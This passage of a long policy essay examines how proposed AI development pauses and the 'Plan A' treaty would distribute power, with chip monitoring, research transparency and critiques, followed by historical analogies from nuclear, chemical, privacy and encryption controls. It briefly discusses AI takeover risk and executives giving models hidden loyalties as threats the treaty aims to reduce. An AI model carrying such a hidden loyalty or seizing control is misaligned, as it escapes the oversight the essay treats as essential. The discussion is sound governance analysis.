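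To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption, inspections and tips from whistleblowers to find existing chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed could break the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to break the upper limit of 10^24.

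The limit on chips would also affect people who only wanted to use a model. Kimi K3 needs 19 H100s just to hold its weights, so a university could no longer run it on its own H100s without monitoring. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would try to replace the inspectors with tamper-resistant devices that can detect whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

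The institute also wants to restrict research, because better algorithms could make even a legal training run dangerous. The upper limit for legal runs is the amount of compute that Barnett thought would eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The institute estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence on them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

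The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could add other powerful states, but the draft is meant to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Countries that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, visa bans and eventually more forceful action to disrupt their projects.

This arrangement would work quite well at preventing anyone from commanding a superintelligence, since neither leading country could build one without breaking the agreement, and each would be watching the other. It would do much worse at giving other countries a say, because a small country could lose the right to train its own models under rules it had no vote on. The institute counts extreme concentration of power through AI surveillance and propaganda among the dangers a halt would reduce, but it thinks humanity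 could probably survive that danger, and it wrote the agreement mainly to prevent extinction.

The conditions for ending the halt may include years of successful alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI. After decades of prohibition, the world could therefore end up with something like MAGIC, and two governments would have had the most influence over when it started.

### How Plan A would work

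*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a way to spread power while AI keeps improving. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had previously written *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or a permanent oligarchy, and *AI 2040* is their recommendation for avoiding both. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

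The two governments would first take control of the chip supply. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers. Each government would send auditors to the other's factories. Officials would also find the chips already in use, most of which are in data centers too big to hide. The post estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

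These chips would go to licensed data centers that both sides could audit, with equipment to show what the chips were doing. In the July 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's team put the initial cost of this equipment at less than $10 billion. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

A government could still use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. According to a comment defending the plan under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts by 2040. The comment also gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by then, which makes an open breakdown a bigger worry than undetected cheating.

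Companies would have to publish how they design, train and align their models, under a policy called total research transparency. The policy doesn't cover customers' conversations, and companies would keep their model weights secret. The two governments would also set a ceiling on how capable AI could be and raise it gradually. Companies that had fallen behind could use the published research to reach the ceiling, and the leaders couldn't go beyond it.

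In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Companies then use this AI to work on alignment. If they haven't solved it by 2040, the governments can extend the pause. Meanwhile, AI and robots do most of the work, the economy roughly doubles every year, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend.

But the chips built during the pause would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore calls for each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centers. The United States could build its own in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China could build in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular "continue" messages from the rival country, whereas Vitalik Buterin's proposed signatures would switch every country's chips on or off together.

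Plan A predicts that in 2035 there will be about ten AI companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson's critique for Forethought, gives the plan's figures for how the world's AI compute is divided among countries. The United States' share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%. America's advantage over China therefore shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one.

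### Is this less concentrated than a race?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that power under Plan A might still be more concentrated than it is today, but would be less concentrated than under the other plans his team considered. He was particularly comparing it with the current race, which he expects to leave a few company heads, or perhaps one president, controlling huge numbers of AI systems.

Plan A would guard against some of the ways Forethought thinks AI could enable a coup. If a company had to publish its training methods, an executive would find it much harder to give a model a hidden loyalty. If a dozen companies had similar AI, no small group would have exclusive access to the best. Kokotajlo compares publication to the list of ingredients on packaged food, which lets customers check for themselves whether a product is healthy.

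But publication wouldn't stop a government from openly training robot soldiers to obey the president. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't. He suggested other measures, including honest AI advisers for voters and limits on using AI to persuade people. His team also expects someone to invent reliable lie detectors, which voters could demand that politicians use. He admitted that a ruler might instead use the detectors to find and remove disloyal officials.

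In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders acknowledged that outsiders would see nearly all the code but only some of the training data. Most of the data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could audit fully, so outsiders would need to trust the auditing AI. One reader preferred to have the weights, because many existing methods for examining a model require them. The defender thought the code and data were more useful, since nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights.

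The argument for keeping weights secret is that publishing them would help attackers more than it would help auditors. Retraining a finished model to ignore its restrictions takes far less compute than training an equally capable model from published code.

Plan A also does little to preserve the power people have because they can refuse to work. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives partly or wholly on the citizens' dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The money would give people a lot of independence while it lasted. But a government that didn't need their labor could end the dividend, and they would have to rely on votes and courts to prevent that. Hadshar worried about a similar situation.

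Around 2040, the governments would hand some of their power to AI that they were confident was aligned. Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but the AI would control things like nuclear weapons and could refuse to help with a coup. This could be a good safeguard if the AI had the right values, but it could also be lock-in, because whoever chose those values would influence politics long after leaving office. The plan makes it possible to destroy new computers if the deal fails, but the handover might be much harder to reverse.

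Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that Plan A focuses too much on the threat from companies and too little on governments, which have caused most of the worst oppression in history. He says its inspections are designed to catch countries cheating on the deal and do little to stop governments from abusing their new powers. Its authors reply that an American president can already take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can see now.

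This reply is partly convincing, because publication would spread some knowledge that governments and companies now keep to themselves. But a reader pointed out that a president who tried to take over a company today would suffer serious political damage and might lose in court. If inspection equipment were already installed in every data center, some abuses would be much easier. One of the plan's defenders conceded that it would increase governments' involvement in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

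### Who settles disagreements?

A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that Plan A omits part of the deal: it explains how China and the United States could destroy each other's data centers, but not how they would decide what to allow before resorting to that. When a dangerous new training method appears in the scenario, the outcome depends on whether most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

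The critic compares this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to keep strength alone from deciding the outcome. Under Plan A, two leaders who disagreed about an algorithm would have to bargain and threaten each other, knowing that either could cripple the other's economy. Giving other countries a deciding vote would solve this, but neither Washington nor Beijing would want to risk being outvoted. The critic suspects that Plan A leaves out a dispute procedure because no version would be acceptable to both sides.

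This affects the concentration of power as well as peace. If the strongest countries decide everything by bargaining, spreading companies across more places doesn't give those places much say. Alexander describes the other members as observers who barely vote. They would get data centers, access to AI and some of the wealth in return for following the rules.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had argued about how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks even public research and mutual destruction without any formal procedure would be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would also make the deal harder to sign, because a president or party leader would be accepting a definite new danger to the economy to reduce an uncertain one from AI.

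The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The proposal predicts that China will sign because it is losing the race, but the critic put the American lead in models at about eight months in July and wasn't sure it would grow. China also leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things an AI economy would need. Kokotajlo agreed that a smaller gap would give China less reason to sign, but said it would give the United States more.

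The gap between published American and Chinese models has looked smaller since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in the plan's figures, the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal, so Chinese leaders might still fear losing. China would also get American research and a larger share of the world's chips, which makes the deal attractive to Beijing but difficult to sell in Washington.

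### Who could read people's conversations?

The same critic argues that governments could use the inspection system to spy on almost everyone. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors would have physical access to data center traffic, including people's exchanges with AI in readable form. In an economy that depends on AI, those exchanges would include business plans, political campaigns and private worries.

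The plan is meant to protect some of this traffic through zero data retention, meaning that a company doesn't store what customers ask or what the AI answers. According to the critic, the plan caps the compute available worldwide at each level of protection. The last column of the table divides those caps among 8.2 billion people.

| Protection for users | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Chips per person |
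|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed zero retention | 100,000 | 1 for every 82,000 people |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | 1 for every 82 people |
| None | 100 billion | About 12 for each person |

If the world used all three allowances in full, 99.9% of the compute would have no guarantee of privacy. One chip can serve many people, so the compute in the first two rows would provide more private AI than one would expect from the ratios. But only relatively weak AI would qualify for the strongest guarantee. The critic adds that the plan includes elaborate threats to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing similar to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

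In his reply, Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. He said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with far more private use, and asked whether those changes would satisfy the critic. One of Plan A's authors later said dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, though better defenses might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. These replies suggest that Plan A's authors consider the ban useful but not essential to the treaty.

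He also argued that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they used it. Another commenter noted that the American government can in theory already read conversations with most AI models, since these run on large companies' servers. With similar models available everywhere, companies might compete by offering better privacy. If European governments used a European service for state secrets, each would have good reason to make sure the others weren't spying on it.

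The critic replied that everyone can benefit even if only a few people run their own models. Similarly, once enough ordinary people use encryption, the police can't treat using it as a sign of guilt. A medium-sized company can also buy servers and offer open models to customers who care about privacy. But the critic admitted that governments would probably ban open weights even without Plan A.

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the proposed chip controls to American rules for medicines like Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which is annoying but hasn't created a police state. AI companies also already monitor users' conversations. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user to the police for writing about gun violence, months before that user killed eight people in Canada.

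Alexander says people could keep their laptops and phones, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world. If production about doubled, governments might have to tax these devices or require chips that can't train AI. The comparison with medicines fits chip factories well but data centers less well, since a pharmacy inspector, unlike a data center inspector, doesn't get access to what every customer is thinking about.

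### What happens if the deal collapses?

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but compares its growing supply of chips to dry tinder. During the pause, the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 25 days) and about 14 hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 625 days).

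Whoever cheated first might therefore win before anyone could respond. A treaty that had spread AI among a dozen companies for ten years could end with one of them, or one government, in control of everything. The threat to destroy the cheater's data centers is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that the other country would carry it out. For example, if the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy, so it might prefer to join the race.

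In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from launching its missiles, which is what everyone wants, but under Plan A the same fear could stop a country from enforcing the deal. Governments would need to stay convinced that a fast race would probably lead to disaster for everyone, including the winner. People who believe AI is easy to control would find this threat especially hard to believe.

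Spreading AI to more countries also makes the threat harder to use. Davidson gives the example of a Europe that has caught up. If some of its data centers are within China's reach and others within America's, the United States can't shut them all down without China's help, and China and Europe could then race ahead together.

Davidson suggests one fix in which highly reliable AI automatically destroys the data centers when it detects a violation. This might make the threat believable, but nobody could stop an attack started by mistake. He leans toward limiting chip production instead and letting software improve slowly. A cheater would then have less spare compute, although secret projects could steal software more easily than chips.

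Davidson's other main worry is that a failed deal would help China win, because China would have caught up on algorithms and possibly on chips. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably make one man dictator of the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. But the added risk of dictatorship might matter more to someone who considers an AI takeover very unlikely.

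### Does every plan have a near twin?

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion objected more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan that leaves the power with the people carrying it out, and that those people will always prefer the second plan. Why would American and Chinese leaders adopt Plan A with its privacy rules when they could adopt it without them?

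The objection is strongest for provisions the leaders don't need for their own purposes. Sorting the main parts of Plan A by whether the leaders need them shows what its twin might look like.

| Part of the plan | Who needs it | What the twin might do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and licensing chips | Both governments, to prevent cheating | Keep it |
| Inspecting each other's training | Both governments, to prevent cheating | Keep it, but show the results only to officials |
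| Publishing research | The public and smaller companies | Drop it |
| Sharing compute with other countries | Those countries, and the two leaders if they need places to build | Share less, or only with allies |
| Keeping conversations private | Users | Drop it |
| Banning new open weights | Both governments, to prevent misuse | Keep it |

Because America and China distrust each other, each would defend the parts of the treaty that let it watch the other. That distrust would do almost nothing to preserve the rest, because neither government has much reason to protect the other's citizens. Alexander likewise worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban on open weights without requiring companies to publish their research.

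Even the plan's defenders treat publication as negotiable. One wrote in the discussion of Krier's criticism that the plan is compatible with less than total research transparency. Kokotajlo would be happy with several independent auditors if full publication proved impossible, though he recognizes that companies or governments might corrupt them. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to negotiate but also brings the plan closer to its twin.

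Some people favor secrecy for safety reasons. A commenter responding to the AI Futures Project proposed restricting knowledge of advanced methods to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that if those researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know the method and could use it without the public knowing it existed.

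But the objection assumes that the people carrying out the plan agree with each other and need nobody else's help. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so the opposition party could demand publication and privacy in return for its votes. Other countries could refuse to host data centers unless they got a share of the compute. People who write constitutions would have more power without a bill of rights, but they sometimes include one to get the constitution ratified. This gives some hope for the American side of the deal, although presidents often avoid the Senate by making agreements that aren't formally treaties. Chinese citizens would have much less influence over China's side.

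The commenter thought that only a complete shutdown could avoid concentrating power. But a shutdown could also concentrate power if armies and spy agencies exempted themselves. Having no treaty wouldn't prevent this either, since companies and governments could then keep their research secret and their best models to themselves without breaking any agreement. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing control, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one dictator. That seems right even if a treaty ends up concentrating power in those governments, provided that the deal holds and they remain rivals.

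The order in which governments act could make the twin less likely. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match its rules. For the near future, his team suggests measures such as protecting whistleblowers, limiting the gap between companies' internal and public models, and reserving perhaps 80% of compute for customers. If Congress passed these measures before it gave anyone new powers over chips, the public would already have some protection when negotiations with China began.

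## What past controls did to the distribution of power

No government has tried anything like Plan A, but governments have restricted other powerful technologies. Critics of a global restriction would expect the enforcers of those controls to have gained more and more power, and temporary bans to have become permanent. People who worry about obedient AI would expect a weapon that does the work of an army to have given power to whoever commands it, with or without a treaty. History partly supports both views, though AI is cheaper to copy than most earlier technologies, and far more people already use it.

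### A world authority that governments rejected

In 1946 the United States proposed putting the atomic bomb under a world authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who advised the State Department that inspections alone would not prevent an arms race. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the raw materials for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on any nuclear work with military uses. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that, if it collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would gain too large an advantage.

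The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, made this plan much less attractive to Moscow. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with an atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the plan partway through after giving up very little. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months and punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

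Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and both worked on bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

This supports Nora Belrose's doubt that rival governments would agree to a strong treaty. It doesn't show whether such an agency would have become tyrannical, because nobody set one up. But power didn't spread very widely without the agency either. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia hold about 83% of them, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*.

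An agency like this would be harder to create for AI. In the 1940s governments owned nearly all nuclear technology and few people used it, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a government would have more to fear from falling behind.

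### Five countries with permission

Governments eventually settled for a weaker control, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

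President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, but American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own.

The treaty's inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency, have far less power than a world police force would. They mainly check that nuclear material a government has declared is still where it should be. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many governments have since voluntarily agreed to let inspectors see more. If inspectors find a violation, their agency can report it to the Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear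 powers has a veto.

The five nuclear powers have never disarmed. In May 2026 some 190 governments met to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, for the third review in a row, failed to agree on a final document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this to the Iran war and to the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran in the text. Iran objected that the latest draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were open to inspectors.

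So a weak inspectorate hasn't protected weaker countries from coercion. Two governments used force themselves, and one of them has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. After more than fifty years, the result is much closer to lasting inequality between states than to the global tyranny Belrose fears. A member can leave with three months' notice, so the inequality isn't completely locked in, but North Korea's experience shows what a country may have to endure if it leaves.

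An AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably be easier to evade and more unequal. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult and leaves traces, but someone who copies a model's weights only needs enough chips to run them. Countries without nuclear weapons can still become rich, as Germany and Japan did, while countries without frontier AI might fall behind in almost every industry. Exclusive rights to AI would therefore give five countries a much bigger advantage over everyone else than exclusive rights to nuclear weapons do.

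### The same rules for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons and never make more. Nearly every country has joined. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023.

Inspectors also visit ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can be turned into weapons. In this respect the convention is a better comparison for AI than the nuclear treaty. Chemical companies have had to accept some paperwork and inspections, but governments haven't found it necessary to watch everyone who buys chemicals.

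The Chemical Weapons Convention formally applies the same rules to every member, but powerful countries have left themselves ways around them. Any member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Congress gave the president authority to refuse such an inspection of an American site on national security grounds. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, while Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

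The convention didn't create a powerful world authority, but it required the great powers to give up only weapons they no longer valued much, and they kept their nuclear ones. Belrose's objection that AI would be far more useful than poison gas is therefore a good one. A stolen AI model can also keep working for as long as the thief has chips and electricity. A recipe for nerve gas spreads as easily as a file, but people still have to manufacture each batch.

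### Did the bomb give presidents more power?

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. The historian Garry Wills argues in his book *Bomb Power* that this authority, and the secrecy around it, permanently changed the presidency. He told NPR's *Examining The U.S. President's Military Might* that presidents had also gained power in earlier wars, but the country had returned to its normal constitutional system afterward. It didn't after 1945, he said, because the government had an enormous secret and began spying on foreigners and Americans to protect it. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb without most of Congress knowing, became a model for later secret programs.

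Wills probably attributes too much of the growth in presidential power to the bomb. In *The Imbalance of Power*, a review of the book in The American Scholar, the historian Paul Boyer noted that presidents had stretched their authority long before 1945. Thomas Jefferson bought Louisiana without Congress's approval, and Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court. Presidents also gained power through agencies unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as those that regulate food, pollution and the stock market.

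Harvard professor Elaine Scarry makes an argument about nuclear weapons that is closer to the one about AI. In a 2014 Harvard Magazine profile, *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she explains that a president who wanted a war used to need both Congress and many willing soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refused to fight, and she attributes the South's defeat in the American Civil War largely to the 250,000 men who deserted. Nuclear weapons put the killing power of a huge army into a few objects that a leader can use without asking the population.

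Scarry thinks that Congress lost its authority over war as a result. Since 1945, presidents have gone to war in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere without a formal declaration. She also counts nine occasions when presidents considered using nuclear weapons. At the time, the public knew about only one, the Cuban missile crisis.

The history of who could order a nuclear attack complicates what seems like strong evidence that technology concentrates power by itself. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* describes how little control the president had at first. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved the order to bomb Japan, while Harry Truman only agreed informally to plans already under way. Under a 1943 agreement, the United States also needed Britain's consent.

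On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He didn't trust the generals with the bomb, and for the rest of his presidency he let the armed forces hold no more than nine complete weapons. In 1948 his National Security Council made it formal policy that only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons.

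No law required that the US president have sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Wills, as Boyer summarizes him, traces that authority to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the act only let the president transfer weapons to the military and did not specify who could order their use. In 1950 the White House wrongly claimed that the president had this power "by law". By January 1961 the armed forces had physical custody of about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons. Authority to use them still came from the president, although Dwight Eisenhower had allowed some commanders to act without him in certain emergencies.

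Truman's rule was therefore a safety measure that kept the bomb away from people he considered too eager to use it, but it left nobody with the right to stop a president. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement, and quotes Kennedy admitting that there was no logical reason for it: "History had given him this power." Critics of AI restrictions can fairly point to this as an emergency rule, adopted without a vote, that gave one official enormous power and lasted almost eighty years.

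Countries have differed in who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave the decision to a committee, the Politburo. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found that countries with prime ministers, such as Britain and India, tend to expect a collective decision, even where one person has the legal authority. The United States, France and Russia treat it as an individual decision. The paper found no evidence that enemies take a threat less seriously when several people have to agree to carry it out.

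The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that in almost every nuclear-armed state, one leader now seems to have the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The usual justification is that missiles could arrive before a committee could meet. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) argues that people overestimate how much the technology dictates this arrangement, since a government could, for example, require two civilians to agree.

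Both explanations seem partly right. Nuclear weapons let a very small group do what once took an army, and time pressure favored making that group even smaller. Governments then decided whether it would be one person or several, and whether anyone could object. Governments have the same choice with military AI, so Forethought's proposal to require several officials to approve major orders is realistic. The American example also suggests making that choice early, before one person's authority becomes a tradition.

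AI could concentrate power within a country much more than nuclear weapons did, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for running a country. During the impeachment proceedings of 1974, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes, but he resigned that August. He couldn't use a missile to arrest senators, replace disloyal officials or win over voters, but an obedient AI workforce might help with all of this. On the other hand, ordinary people have never had nuclear weapons, while many already have fairly good AI.

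### Why some moratoria ended

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett bases his fear that a temporary pause would become permanent partly on past moratoria. He sorts them into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Because he chose only a few examples, the reasons they ended or lasted are more informative than the number in each group.

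In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as no evidence of harm appeared.

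This moratorium ended quickly because the people who had called for it wanted to get back to work. They could also agree on what would make an experiment safe enough, such as a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. AI researchers also want to continue their work, but they have no comparable safety standard to agree on.

Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as permanent because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. He leaves out that the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later. The 1963 treaty held up better because its members could go on testing underground, and because other countries could detect the fallout from an open-air test from far away, without inspectors.

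The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty favored the countries that were ahead. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already carried out many tests and knew how to continue testing underground. France and China were still developing their weapons, so they refused to sign and tested in the open air for years. A cap on AI training could look equally unfair to countries that are behind. It would also be harder to verify from a distance than the test ban was, because a training run produces no fallout.

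Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power is Barnett's best example of a short pause that became permanent. Angela Merkel's government imposed it after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and at first it shut only the country's oldest reactors. That summer parliament voted to close all of them by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

German opposition to nuclear power predated the moratorium. The country had a large antinuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002, which Merkel delayed only months before the Fukushima accident. Elected politicians made each of these decisions, and their successors could have reversed them, at least until the operators began dismantling the reactors. Power companies lost a lot of money, but no regulator gained control over ordinary citizens.

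Barnett is right that a pause can easily outlast its deadline, particularly if a popular movement already wants a ban, as Anton Leicht also warned. The German case gives much less support to the prediction that a long ban needs a police state. But a reactor is too big to hide and, unlike an AI model, can't be copied. Germany could also buy electricity from other sources, including French nuclear plants. A country that gave up frontier AI might have no good substitute, and enforcing its ban would get harder as training became cheaper.

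### Privacy law and the biggest companies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers unusually good data on whether regulation helps large companies. It limits how organizations collect and use personal information, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examined what happened to the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services.

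Researchers used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 and record which suppliers each site used. The software connected through France so that sites would treat it as a European visitor. Before enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began on 25 May, the average site used 14.5 suppliers. A week later it used about two fewer, a drop of roughly 15%. Most of the fall happened within a couple of days of the deadline, so the law probably caused it.

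The websites mostly kept their biggest suppliers. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. In the same situation with social media suppliers, sites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The table gives the index for the whole market and its four largest parts.

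| Market | Before enforcement | One week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Dividing 10,000 by the concentration index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. In advertising, that number fell from about 29 to 23 in a week. Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration across the whole market. Concentration among the remaining suppliers fell by 6.2%.

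By the end of the year, most of the effect had disappeared, although advertising remained somewhat more concentrated. It's hard to know why, because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group of unaffected sites. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore some of the rules. The rebound therefore doesn't prove that a strictly enforced law would have only a temporary effect.

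Johnson and colleagues discuss other research with slightly different results. Christian Peukert and colleagues, who collected data from the perspective of an American visitor, also found that concentration increased and that Google was dominant. Ran Zhuo and colleagues found no effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet. This is compatible with increased concentration among these suppliers, because they account for little internet traffic.

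Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital worried about breaking a new AI law might choose OpenAI or Google over a small company because a large supplier seems more likely to comply. The small company could download a good open-weight model, but it would still lack a large supplier's legal department. However, the GDPR applied to nearly everyone who handled Europeans' data, while the usual proposals for frontier AI would mostly burden a few giant developers. Such rules could help smaller competitors, as Quintin Pope thought a pause would.

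Market share also isn't the same as power over people. A website that kept Google in 2018 could drop it later, and many sites went back to using more suppliers. If a licensing rule barred new companies from competing, customers would have a much harder time leaving.

### The code that got out

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a license to export it, and the government usually approved only codes that its intelligence agencies could break. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one with 40-bit keys for foreigners.

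Each bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper might have to try. The 40-bit export version had 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about a trillion, and the 128-bit American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke the export version in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. American officials had deliberately created a capability gap between their own agencies and people abroad, and they wanted something similar at home. In 1993 they proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it.

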